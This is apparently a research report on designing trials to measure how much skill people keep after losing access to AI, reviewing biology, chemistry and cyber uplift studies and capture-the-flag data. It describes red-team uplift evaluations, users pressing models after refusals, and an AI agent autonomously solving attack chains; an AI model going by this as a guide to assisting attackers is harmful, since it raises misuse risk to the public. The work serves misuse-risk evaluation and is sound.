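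Because each test is also practice, Tatel describes a design in which some people return only for the earlier test, others only for the later one, and the rest for both. Using the skill between tests may also slow its decay, even if that use is as rare as in Tatel's example of doctors who may see only two patients in five years who need a particular emergency procedure. Most trials would ask participants not to practise during the delay, and so would underestimate how much skill a persistent attacker would keep. Participants should also report any AI use in that period, because someone who keeps asking a chatbot about the subject hasn't really lost access.

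### What people may use

Five access regimes cover most of the situations that matter for misuse:

| People may use | What the test measures | Loss of access it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Skill | The user loses the model and every file, for instance in a police raid |
| Their own notes | Skill and whatever they chose to write down | A ban, when the user kept a notebook |
| Saved chats and code | Skill and the model's earlier output | A ban, when the user copied everything first |
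| Internet search without AI | Skill, including the ability to find and apply public information | A ban by every AI provider, with the web still available |
| An open-weight model | Skill, skill at using AI, and help from the substitute | The loss of the best model but not of all models |

Comparing results across regimes separates skill from kept materials. Suppose the pass rates in the running example, 26% after practice with AI and 20% after practice with search, came from a test that allowed people's own notes. Suppose also that the rates are 18% and 14% from memory alone, and 41% and 23% with all their saved files. The retained gain is 4 points from memory, 6 with notes and 18 with saved files. Kept materials account for 14 of those 18 points, so a trial that allowed saved files and reported 18 points of "lasting skill" would greatly overstate the skill people retained.

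The comparison is fair only if the search group is also allowed to keep what it saved, including web pages and code. In laboratory studies, the rules must also cover physical products, because a participant who starts the test with a sample left over from practice may be able to skip the hardest steps.

The open-weight regime measures how much of the uplift people could recover with a model that no provider can withdraw, so it is not an unassisted test. Its results will go out of date as better models appear. Both groups need the same model at the test, since the AI group could otherwise look more skilled just because it had a better one.

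Randomly assigning people to regimes gives the clearest comparison but divides the sample into small groups. Releasing resources in stages requires fewer participants. Everyone begins from memory, then receives their notes after an hour and their saved files an hour later, and researchers record progress at each stage. The AI group and the search group can still be compared fairly at every stage, but the improvement from one stage to the next does not isolate the value of the new resource, because people have also had another hour to work.

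### How quickly people relearn

Two people who both fail a test after three months may differ greatly in skill. Suppose each originally needed 20 hours of practice to reach the standard, and one now reaches it again in 4 hours while the other takes 18. A pass-or-fail test gives them the same result, although the first could be ready within a day.

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus devised a measure of this difference in the nineteenth century. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, define savings as

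savings = (L − R) ÷ L

where L is the time people first needed to reach a standard and R is the time they need to reach it again after a delay. Savings are (20 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.8 for the first person and (20 − 18) ÷ 20 = 0.1 for the second. In one of Ebbinghaus's experiments, learning a set of nonsense syllables from the beginning took 1,270 seconds on average. If he had gone through the set 64 times the day before, he needed only 454.

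Early studies of physical skill found savings over much longer periods. According to Tatel, Swift (1906) practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. When they resumed, Swift and others who tested themselves this way usually did worse than when they had stopped, but they relearned faster than they had originally learned.

Murre and Chessa show that if skill grows in proportion to practice time, savings equal the fraction of the skill that remains after the delay, however long the original learning took. If a fraction *f* remains, people need R = L × (1 − *f*) hours to rebuild the missing part, and putting this into the formula gives savings of exactly *f*. The measure would therefore be useful for comparing groups that finished practice at different levels.

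Learning a laboratory or cyber task probably doesn't progress so evenly, and if it doesn't, a saving of 0.6 is not necessarily twice a saving of 0.3. Murre and Chessa repeat two other cautions from Nelson (1985). People get better at being tested, which can look like memory, and the measure can be unreliable if they have to get a perfect score. A standard such as 80% correct reduces the second problem.

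Practice with AI creates a further difficulty, because the original time isn't comparable with the time people later need alone. If people produce a working result in 10 hours with a model and later need 15 hours to do it alone, the formula gives (10 − 15) ÷ 10 = −0.5. The negative score doesn't mean they forgot more than they knew, because the first 10 hours included the model's work and so didn't measure how long they took to learn. Researchers should instead compare the time the AI group needs to reach the standard alone with the time people without AI practice need.

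### What an hour with AI is worth

Flight schools needed the same comparison when they began to replace flying lessons with simulators. They wanted to know how much time in the air each hour on the ground would save. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, credits the solution to papers that Stanley Roscoe published in 1971 and 1972. It is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

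ratio = (C − X) ÷ S

C is the time untrained people need to reach the standard in the aircraft, X is the time needed by people who trained in the simulator first, and S is the time they spent in the simulator.

Suppose people in a misuse trial need 30 hours of practice without AI to reach a standard. Others practise with AI for 10 hours, lose access, and then need 22 more hours without it. The ratio is (30 − 22) ÷ 10 = 0.8, so each hour of practice with AI replaced 48 minutes of practice without it.

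A ratio below 1 means that people learned more slowly by practising with AI than by practising alone. Those who started with AI took 10 + 22 = 32 hours, 2 hours longer than those who always worked alone. After their 10 hours with the model, they were about as far along as someone who had practised alone for 8. Their retained gain would therefore be positive compared with people who had not practised at all, and probably negative compared with people who had practised for 10 hours without AI. Percent transfer, a simpler measure, would be 8 ÷ 30, or 27%, but it leaves out the 10 hours spent with the model.

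Slower practice can still be worthwhile if it is cheaper. Williges, Roscoe and Williges describe a comparison of two ground trainers. Eleven hours in the newer one saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of 1.00, while 11 hours in a trainer from the Second World War saved 9, a ratio of 0.82. An hour in the old trainer cost $10 with an instructor, compared with $16 in the new one and $22 in the aircraft. Each dollar spent on the old trainer therefore saved $1.80 of flying, compared with $1.38 for the new one. An attacker might prefer 10 hours of asking a model questions to 8 hours of bench work that uses up scarce materials or attracts attention.

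The ratio also depends on how much people practise. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave groups of student pilots 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer. Those who passed needed an average of 45.4, 40.3, 38.6 and 37.9 hours in the aircraft. The ratio was 1.72 for 3 hours in the trainer, 0.97 for 7 and 0.68 for 11. Each of the last four hours in the trainer saved only about ten minutes of flying.

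The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the averages, which include only the 46 of 65 students who passed. Povenmire and Roscoe also used performance scores to estimate when each student had reached the standard. These estimates gave similar averages, but the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.29). A misuse trial should state how many hours of AI practice its ratio refers to and should include people who never reach the standard, for example by reporting the share of each group who reach it within 40 hours.

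### Learning something new without the model

Most tests of transfer have people solve problems without outside help or resources. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of isolating juries, and argue that it understates what people have learned. They propose also testing "preparation for future learning", meaning how well people learn something new when they have texts, colleagues and the chance to try again.

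In one of their studies, ten-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced hopeless plans, so by the usual test the college students' extra years of education had made no difference. The researchers then asked each group what they would want to find out. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students were much more likely to ask about habitats, predators and the specialists a plan would need. Bransford and Schwartz infer that the college students were better prepared to learn about eagles. This inference is reasonable, but better questions are only indirect evidence of faster learning.

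The argument applies to attackers who have time, access to information and the chance to recover from mistakes. Someone who worked with a model for a month may be unable to finish a task from memory but still know which terms to search for, which sources to trust and what a successful result looks like. A memory-only test would make that person look harmless. The argument applies much less to someone who must act within minutes, cannot tell whether a step has worked or gets only one attempt, such as an intruder whose first mistake alerts the defenders.

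Researchers can test this ability directly. After the delay, they could give everyone the same manual for an unfamiliar instrument, two hours to learn to measure salt in soup with it, and feedback after each attempt. If the AI group improves faster than the search group, its practice prepared it better for learning, even if the two groups' first attempts were equally poor. Researchers should record those first attempts separately, because people relearn during a test and a single final score would combine what they remembered with what they had just worked out.

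### Hands-on skill and spotting errors

Someone who can recite every step of a procedure may still be unable to perform it. Tatel therefore excludes spoken and written answers from the definition of procedural skill, and gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised a difficult recipe but cannot cook it precisely under time pressure. A written test after a laboratory trial would measure recall but not the manual skill that made the laboratory necessary.

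An instrument should score the hands-on part wherever possible. In the food-dye task, the score could be how close each reading comes to the true value. People can trade accuracy for speed, so a group that works faster and makes more errors than before has not necessarily lost skill. Tatel suggests that instructions affect this choice, so researchers should tell everyone whether to aim for speed or accuracy, and record both.

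Staff must also decide when to help. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts guided people who were stuck, and people who failed could try again after more advice. This let researchers observe more of the procedure, but a second attempt reflects both earlier learning and the new advice. Only work people complete before getting any help should count towards a retained gain.

Spotting errors is a separate ability, and it matters more after a ban, when an attacker may have only old notes or a less reliable model. During preparation for the Los Alamos study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. This confused the volunteers, who were beginners, but someone who knew the equipment would have dismissed the instruction.

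To test this without AI, researchers can give people written instructions for the food-dye task, some correct and some with a planted mistake, such as a mislabelled sample. They need to score people's responses to both kinds. Suppose one person finds 80% of the mistakes but also rejects 60% of the correct instructions, while another finds 60% of the mistakes and rejects only 10% of the correct instructions. The first person found more mistakes mainly by rejecting most instructions, and the second is much better at telling good instructions from bad. Trattner recommends varying whether advice is correct independently of task difficulty, since people might otherwise appear to miss mistakes when the task was too hard for them. The planted mistakes must be harmless even if nobody notices them.

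### The risk of teaching participants

A trial of lasting skill gives people weeks of practice, tests them, and tests them again. This is also a good way to teach, so a better study may teach its participants more. An ordinary uplift trial carries some of this risk, but a retention study adds to it by having people use the skill again just as they are beginning to forget it.

The main protection is a harmless stand-in task. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. The materials must be harmless, and no likely mistake may make them dangerous. They also want researchers to observe participants at all times, and they recommend formal ethical review even where the law does not require it. The Los Alamos review board approved their study before anyone enrolled.

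These measures mainly protect participants, but the risk from a retained skill is to other people. Making a harmless product does not remove that risk, because participants can apply what they learned to something else. Romero-Severson and colleagues also want the task to represent what an attacker would do, but a more realistic task would teach skills that are more useful to an attacker. The food-dye task is safe partly because it involves little of what makes dangerous biology difficult, so a large retained gain on it would be weak evidence about a real threat.

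Researchers can reduce the risk without giving up the measurement. They can choose techniques that ordinary college courses teach, so that participants learn only what they could have learned by enrolling in one. They can also divide a longer procedure among several groups so that nobody practises all of it, although the trial would then not test whether one person could put the parts together. Recruiting people whose jobs already require similar skills would also lower the risk, because they have less to learn, but the results might not apply to novices.

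A misuse trial needs to end differently from studies in other fields. Trattner's protocol ends by giving participants reliable corrections, which is right for people who may have come to believe something false. In a misuse trial, explaining participants' mistakes could teach them the skills they still lack. Staff should correct any misunderstanding that could injure someone and otherwise say little about technique. They should also collect notes, saved chats, code and samples, and tell participants about the collection before they agree to take part.

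## What biology and chemistry trials show about retained skill

No public biology trial appears to have retested people without a model after they had practised with one. But some trials recorded how people worked on each attempt, and these records hint at which parts of the gain would remain if people lost access to the model.

### Eight weeks at the bench

In the eight-week Active Site trial, four of the 77 novices with AI models completed all three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports the results for single tasks:

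| Task | Passed with AI | Passed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis, and so few people finished the core sequence that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

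The AI group still had its models when the trial ended, so the results set only rough limits on the retained gain. Assuming that having a model never made anyone do worse, the retained gain on the cell task could be anywhere from −55.3 points to the full uplift of 13.5 points.

The core sequence is harder to interpret, because uplift could be near zero even if people gained skill they could keep. They might have learned more with a model than they would have from the internet, but then failed because they followed its mistakes.

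### Signs of learning in the records

People with AI models passed the cell task about six days sooner on average. That average counts anyone who hadn't passed by the end as taking the full 53 days, so it reflects more people passing as well as people passing faster. Half of the AI group had passed by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Hong and colleagues caution that people worked on several tasks at once, so these times reflect overall efficiency more than speed at growing cells.

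The AI group also needed fewer attempts to succeed, with a median of 3 compared with 4 without AI on the cell task, and 5 compared with 8 on the liquid-measuring task. People who succeeded with AI had therefore typically practiced less. They may have learned more from each attempt because they could use the model to find out what had gone wrong. Or the model's advice may have prevented mistakes, which saves attempts but also removes chances to learn.

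The liquid-measuring task is the best guide to manual skill, because participants can get instructions from a model but must do the measuring themselves. They had to dilute a yellow food dye to 15 different strengths, each within 5% of the correct value. The AI group succeeded sooner, with a median of about two days compared with three, but the final pass rates were close, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −9 to 17 percentage points. If the test mostly measures manual skill, both groups would probably keep most of that skill without AI, and the lasting gain from AI would be small.

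The cell task required three successful rounds of growth in a row, and most of the AI group's advantage came from getting the procedure to work once. In the AI group, 75% completed at least one round, compared with 64% of the internet group. Of those people, 53 of 58 in the AI group (91%) and 42 of 49 in the internet group (86%) went on to complete all three. If the first success is the main obstacle, someone who loses access after that point may keep much of the advantage. But the AI group still had its models during the later rounds, and the people who got through the first round may have differed between the groups.

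Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A ban would leave the videos available, so people who learned the hands-on work mainly from them would perform almost as well in the lab. The survey is weak evidence for this, though, because the AI group could split its votes among models from three companies, and the combined total for those models may have exceeded YouTube's.

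Between weeks 2 and 8, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them. Hong and colleagues attribute this change to the models' failure to meet practical needs, which is at least as plausible as the possibility that people were learning to manage alone. The tasks also changed during those weeks, and the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task.

If results had depended heavily on the model, we might expect people who used it more to have passed more often. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of passing the cell task, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a strong relationship or none. People who struggle may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

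Even modest lasting skill could matter. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, policymakers would learn more from a retention test of basic techniques than from a retest of the whole core sequence, which almost nobody completed.

### What people learn from wrong advice

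Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how many people in the AI group had a realistic chance of passing the DNA task. Sixty of them requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong components. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people passed, so the success rate for the bench work could have been as high as 41%.

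A model can choose the components entirely at the computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, so a new trial would probably find more uplift on this task. Much of the additional uplift could be access-dependent, because people who get the right choice from a model don't have to learn how to make it. They could also easily write the choice down and still have it after a ban.

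Wrong advice can also leave people with false beliefs. Someone who spent weeks using a wrong method that a model recommended might keep using it after losing access, and then do worse than someone who had learned from a textbook. The retained gain could therefore be negative even if people with AI practised as long and as hard as those without it.

### A proposal for reanalysing the chat logs

Active Site collected chat logs, search histories, laboratory notebooks, the results of submitted attempts and records of which programs people had open. The AI group sent its models more than 60,000 requests, an average of 23 per person per day. Researchers could use these records to study learning as well as bad advice. The method below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

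Researchers would check whether people needed less help each time they repeated a procedure. Suppose two people each complete three rounds of cell growth, and their cells stay healthy throughout. One sends the model 20 requests in the first round, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, while the other sends 20, 19 and 18. Both pass, but the first person seems to have learned the procedure, while the second still relies on the model.

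Counting requests alone could mislead researchers, so they should also sort each request by whether the person wanted the next instruction, an explanation, a check of their own plan or help with a problem. Two people who don't know how each attempt turned out could sort a random sample by hand, and a model could sort the rest once its choices matched theirs closely enough. The main sign of learning would be that people asked for fewer instructions while their results stayed as good or improved. If requests fell and results got worse, the person had more likely given up.

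People may also stop asking the model because they have saved the answer. The notebooks would show who had written the procedure down, and the computer records might show who had reopened an old chat. Researchers would also need to count web searches and videos, since someone might have switched from the model to YouTube.

Researchers could compare the AI group with the internet group, whose searches should also fall as people learn. A search and a request to a model are different units, so researchers would compare the percentage falls. If searches fell by 70% between the first and third rounds and requests to models fell by 30%, the AI group would seem slower to become independent.

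Some people in the AI group probably completed whole attempts without consulting a model. Those attempts are the closest thing in the trial to an unassisted test. But people chose when to work without a model, presumably when they felt confident, so the success rate on those attempts would overstate what the whole group could do if banned from using one.

This analysis could not estimate the retained gain, because everyone in the AI group could return to the models at any time, but it could help researchers decide which tasks most need a test without AI. Since the logs contain detailed laboratory advice, the researchers should analyse them inside the organisation that holds them and publish only counts.

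Adding such a test to the next trial may not be very expensive. METR (2026) notes that most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. By the same reasoning, a final week without models would mainly require another week of pay, supplies and staff time.

### Written problems and models that do better alone

The Scale AI and SecureBio study found a much larger uplift on biology problems at a computer. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for novices with models, roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gap was even larger on one programming task, where average scores were 0.78 with models and 0.17 without them.

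Models working alone often did even better than novices using models. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 0.49, while novices using models scored 0.25. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. People did sometimes add something, since novices with models did better than any model alone on one set of difficult general questions.

On most of these problems, people could have earned their scores just by passing on some of the models' answers, and other findings fit this explanation. About 80% of the people with models asked directly for the answer to a key question, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Answers written with AI were longer and had more of the step-by-step lists typical of language models, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that many contained text from a model. When people with models said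 they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, so they often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

This evidence suggests dependence on access but does not prove it. A good tutor also scores higher than a pupil, but the gap doesn't show how much the pupil has learned. About 77% of the people with models asked for explanations, and 83% tried to verify the models' output. After a long design task, one participant reported having "genuinely understood" the biological system. People often overestimate what they have learned, but we can't assume that someone who received an answer learned nothing from it.

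Evidence from office work makes it more plausible that novices depend on access to AI. Wiles and colleagues found no sign of learning even among consultants who had to contribute to their tasks, and novices who can copy a complete answer have even less need to learn.

Only an unassisted test could establish dependence, and part of the study came close to one. Ten participants alternated between tasks with and without models for two months, so they did most of their unassisted work after some practice with AI. But because they alternated strictly, they gained experience with models and with internet research at the same rate. If their unassisted scores improved, researchers could not tell which kind of practice was responsible.

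If, for example, one person did most of the earlier virology tasks with a model and another did most of them without, researchers could compare how they did on later virology tasks without AI. With ten people, this could provide only a hint. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants when they felt they were "just finding answers, versus actually learning the underlying biological principles". Researchers could check whether people who reported learning did better on later tasks without AI.

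One result suggests that saved materials can replace access to a model. In a long virology design exercise, novices without models scored 0.58 on average and novices with them scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models added nothing because everyone received the key published paper at the start. If so, a model's main contribution to such a task may be finding the right source, and a user who had saved that source would lose little from a ban. The evidence is weak because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

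### Knowledge and skill at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot was small, but larger trials can use the distinction Romero-Severson and colleagues draw between knowledge-based uplift, which helps someone describe or plan a task, and "real uplift", which helps an unskilled person carry it out in a laboratory. They argue that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for untrained people, so a study of written plans can miss the hardest part.

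Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about half the time. The paper reports that after two attempts, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had succeeded, but the internet group's successes add up to two, with one on the first attempt and one on the second.

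Romero-Severson and colleagues define real uplift as raising a person's skills to the point of competence, but they measured competence while ChatGPT was available, so real uplift is still a form of assisted performance. The AI group still had ChatGPT for the second attempt, which repeated a familiar task, so that attempt did not test retention either.

A model can supply a plan, but people have to do the hands-on practice themselves. After weeks of working with AI, they might therefore still handle the equipment well without it but struggle to choose materials or adapt the method. A trial could test this by scoring planning and bench work separately after access ends. If this is right, a single pass-or-fail score would understate people's skill, because someone who got a working plan from another source could use the manual skill immediately.

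Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend detailed observation over tests of statistical significance, because participants vary so much and these studies are usually small. Observation is well suited to studying how people learn. Staff who watch each step could record whether someone works from memory, notes or the screen. But observation cannot show how much of the learning is due to the model, since people also learn from practice, videos and their own mistakes.

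### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run uplift trials, most of which test written plans. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's novice trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. More recent trials have tested experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that PhD-level biologists using the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 33-participant trial in which experts averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

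OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports how well the model does by itself on biology benchmarks. These results show what help is available, but they don't measure what users learn. In the trials that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, models made little or no measurable difference to people's plans or answers, but those models are far out of date.

Someone banned from a model after finishing a written plan would also keep the plan, and would lose only the model's help with revising it. Even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial were not fully workable, so after a ban the people who wrote them would have had to find and correct the faults using their own knowledge or another source.

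Experts are probably better than novices at finding mistakes in a plan without the model, because they can recognise which parts are doubtful. Companies could test this at little extra cost by collecting the participants' plans, removing access to the model, and then asking everyone to find a planted mistake in a harmless plan from a related field.

No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists with lab work. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. The available evidence therefore comes from experts doing written work, where a model can do much of the task, and from novices doing lab work.

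### The gap in chemistry

There is even less public evidence from studies of people on chemical misuse. No published trial appears to have given people a hands-on chemistry task with and without AI and then tested them again after access ended. The red-team study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* included chemistry, but it could show a retained gain only if the teams had later worked without a model.

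Recent work on chemistry has also tested models without human users. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI developed with a US government centre to test whether models assist with chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Unpublished human trials may exist, since Signature Science (2026), a company that runs uplift studies, says it designs laboratory tests of both biological and chemical uplift. Active Site says researchers could extend its method to chemical synthesis skills.

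Some of the biological findings probably apply to chemistry as well. In both fields, people choose materials and a method largely at a computer, and a wrong choice can ruin careful work at the bench. A user can save a correct choice and reuse it after a ban. The fields also share some manual techniques. Active Site's food-dye task is as much chemistry as biology, and its similar pass rates suggest that practice with a model adds little lasting skill at measuring liquids.

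Other findings may not apply to both fields, because living material can reproduce. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that people can replicate biological agents with commonly available equipment, so someone who succeeds once with a model's help may have a sample they can grow again. A chemical product runs out, and making more means repeating the work. After a ban, kept samples may therefore matter more in biology and retained skill more in chemistry.

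Practice is also often faster in chemistry than in biology. Cells take days to grow, and the people who passed the cell task had typically made only three or four attempts. Many chemical procedures take less than a day, so eight weeks would allow far more repetition. The extra practice should make manual skill last longer, but it would also give the internet group more chances to catch up. The retained gain could therefore be larger or smaller than in biology.

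A mistake in the cell task usually meant starting again with new cells, but a mistake in chemistry can injure the person who makes it. People may therefore have fewer chances to learn by trial and error, and a model's advice could make more difference while they have access to it. The size of the uplift does not transfer, because the 13.5 points on the cell task and the threefold increase in accuracy on written problems both depend on the particular tasks and on the models available in 2025.

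A first retention trial in chemistry could use a school exercise, such as measuring the acidity of vinegar. It produces nothing dangerous, and the right answer is easy to check. It requires careful handling and a calculation, which researchers could score separately. Two weeks after losing access to the model, people who practised with it might still take accurate readings but be unable to calculate the acidity from them. That would support the prediction that people keep manual skills but not the planning and reasoning the model helped with.

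## What cyber trials show about retained skill

Cyber attacks involve no bench work, so users don't have to practise a manual skill that the model lacks. A novice working with a 2025 chatbot still had to type commands, read the results and decide what to try next, and could learn from doing so. By 2026, an AI agent could do most of that work. No public cyber trial appears to have retested people after they lost access to AI. The evidence on retained skill is therefore indirect, and comes from trials of assisted work, competition results and reports on criminals.

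### Novices and technical users in the RAND trial

RAND gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, which are series of linked questions that guide participants through a complete attack on a practice system. Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

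RAND's estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and the contrast between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If each comparison involved about 40 people with AI and 40 without, the margin of error could be as much as ±22 percentage points for each uplift and about ±31 for the 13-point gap between the two uplifts. RAND suggests that AI may narrow differences in skill, as other studies have found, but any narrowing could disappear as soon as access ends.

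Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these results were not significant either. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true speed-up for any one person would be larger.

Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Refusals reduce what people achieve with a model, but they may also force people to work out more for themselves. A model with strict safeguards could therefore produce a smaller uplift than a permissive one but leave its users with more skill.

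RAND reports no test after access ended, so its trial, like the Active Site trial, sets only loose limits on the retained gain. Assuming again that having AI never made anyone do worse, the novices' retained gain on the easiest chain could be anything from negative to the full 18 points.

### Help at the start

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and attributes it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than to a boost on every task.

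Basic skills have a good chance of lasting. A beginner who learns to start a program, read an error message and look up an unfamiliar term will use those skills on every later question and can apply them to other systems. But textbooks and videos teach the same basics, so people who practise with internet search may soon catch up, which would shrink the retained gain.

Motivation could also outlast access. Someone who thought hacking was beyond them but got through the first stage may keep trying after a ban and learn the rest from other sources. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. But losing the model could also discourage people, since Liu and colleagues found that adults who had just lost AI skipped more problems than those who had never had it.

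AI may also help beginners set up their computers, and a working setup is a kept material that would survive a ban.

The onboarding pattern could instead have appeared because the first questions were the only ones easy enough for 2025 models to answer reliably. Novices who pasted in those answers would have learned little. The order of the questions could also create the pattern if researchers counted only the people who reached each one. Suppose that 40 of 100 novices without AI answer the first question, and 20 of them answer the second. With AI, 60 of 100 answer the first, including 20 weaker novices who would otherwise have been stuck, and 25 answer the second. AI has enabled five more people to answer the second question, but the success rate among those who reached it has fallen from 50% to 42%.

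A one-person case study supports the idea that AI helps people get started. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed an undergraduate who had about six years of experience running computer systems but almost none in security. Over nearly a year, she used an AI agent on practice challenges and compared her results with those of 29 people who had attempted a national competition. The agent gave her an overview and a structure to follow, and she tried many strategies while spending little time on each. She may have learned how to approach a problem without learning how to carry out each step. The student was also one of the paper's two authors, and she never worked without AI during the study.

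### Separating learning from momentum

A novice who gets further along a chain of steps may have learned something, or may just not have given up at the first obstacle. To tell which, researchers could test everyone without AI a week later on a new practice network. Each question would start from its own saved position, so failing one would not prevent anyone from attempting the next.

Researchers could let half the people in each practice group stop whenever they liked and require the other half to keep working on each question until they solved it or 30 minutes had passed. Suppose that, among people free to stop, those who practised with AI solve 30% of the questions and those who practised with search solve 20%. If the gap disappears among people who have to keep working, the AI group's advantage was mainly persistence. If a gap of about 10 points remains, the AI group probably learned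 more. Researchers should pay for each correct answer, because people can sit through the 30 minutes without trying.

A third practice group, whose members use internet search but have the first question solved for them by staff, would help explain the original onboarding effect. If they then got as far along the chain as people with AI, most of AI's benefit on the later questions would have come from getting people past the first one. If the AI group still did better than this group on first questions a week later, that would be evidence that using the model had taught them something that being given the first solution had not.

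### Competition results before and after AI

The largest dataset on cyber skills over time comes from picoCTF, a capture-the-flag competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Participants investigate deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of results, and the 2026 competition alone had 14,286 participants.

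Among students who returned for a second competition before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile (the share of the field they beat). Among those whose second competition came after 2023, only 41% did. These percentages measure how many students moved up the rankings. They don't measure how fast anyone learned, though the university's summary describes the later group as improving at nearly half the earlier rate.

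In 2026, nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Almost a quarter solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021.

These two changes are linked, because a student's percentile depends on how everyone else scores. A student might solve 10 challenges one year and beat 60% of the field, then solve 15 the next year while more than half the field solves at least 16. That student would have improved but fallen in the rankings. The best 50 teams in 2026 solved every challenge, so their scores had no room to improve.

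Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this effect but doubt that it explains a gap of 43 points. They also report less improvement on hard challenges. If they measured this by the number of challenges each student solved, a stronger field would not explain it. They argue that if 2026 had simply attracted more talented people, performance would have risen uniformly, but newcomers did better and returning students improved less. That argument is weak where it relies on percentiles, because stronger newcomers push returning students down the rankings regardless of why the newcomers are stronger.

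The two groups of returning students also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The earlier group contains 800 people who competed in 2021 and returned in 2022, when the organisers had expanded the beginner track. The later group contains 3,824 people and probably includes more with only a casual interest. The competition also went from 14 days to 10 in 2025. Kearns and colleagues say the gap remains after they control for how long students had been on the platform, but this doesn't account for the other differences.

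A more serious difficulty is that no one was required to compete without AI. Kearns and colleagues could not observe who used it, so a score in 2026 may reflect assisted performance, unassisted performance or a mixture. Newcomers may have been better prepared because they had studied with a model, or they may have been no better prepared and used one during the contest. In 2026, the first correct answer to a hard challenge typically came five minutes after the competition opened, compared with about 40 minutes the year before. This suggests that some teams used AI during the contest, but not that most newcomers did.

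Some users did not check their agents' work. Several participants who were contesting their disqualification told the organisers that their agents had found made-up flags on websites and submitted them as answers. Some asked the university to get the websites taken down. Kearns and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary because it comes from a small share of the participants. These participants could hardly have learned how to solve those challenges, since their agents had not solved them.

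To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to randomly assign returning students to practice for a season with or without AI, then test both groups in a supervised room. Until someone does this, the nearest controlled evidence comes from experiments on learning to program. The competition results are consistent with the learning loss that Shen and Tamkin found in that setting, but they would look much the same if students had kept learning at the old rate while competing against many AI users.

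### When an agent does the work

A few months after the trial ended, RAND reran the same challenges without human participants. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands and write software by itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that people with 2025 chatbots had almost never completed in eight hours. Using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

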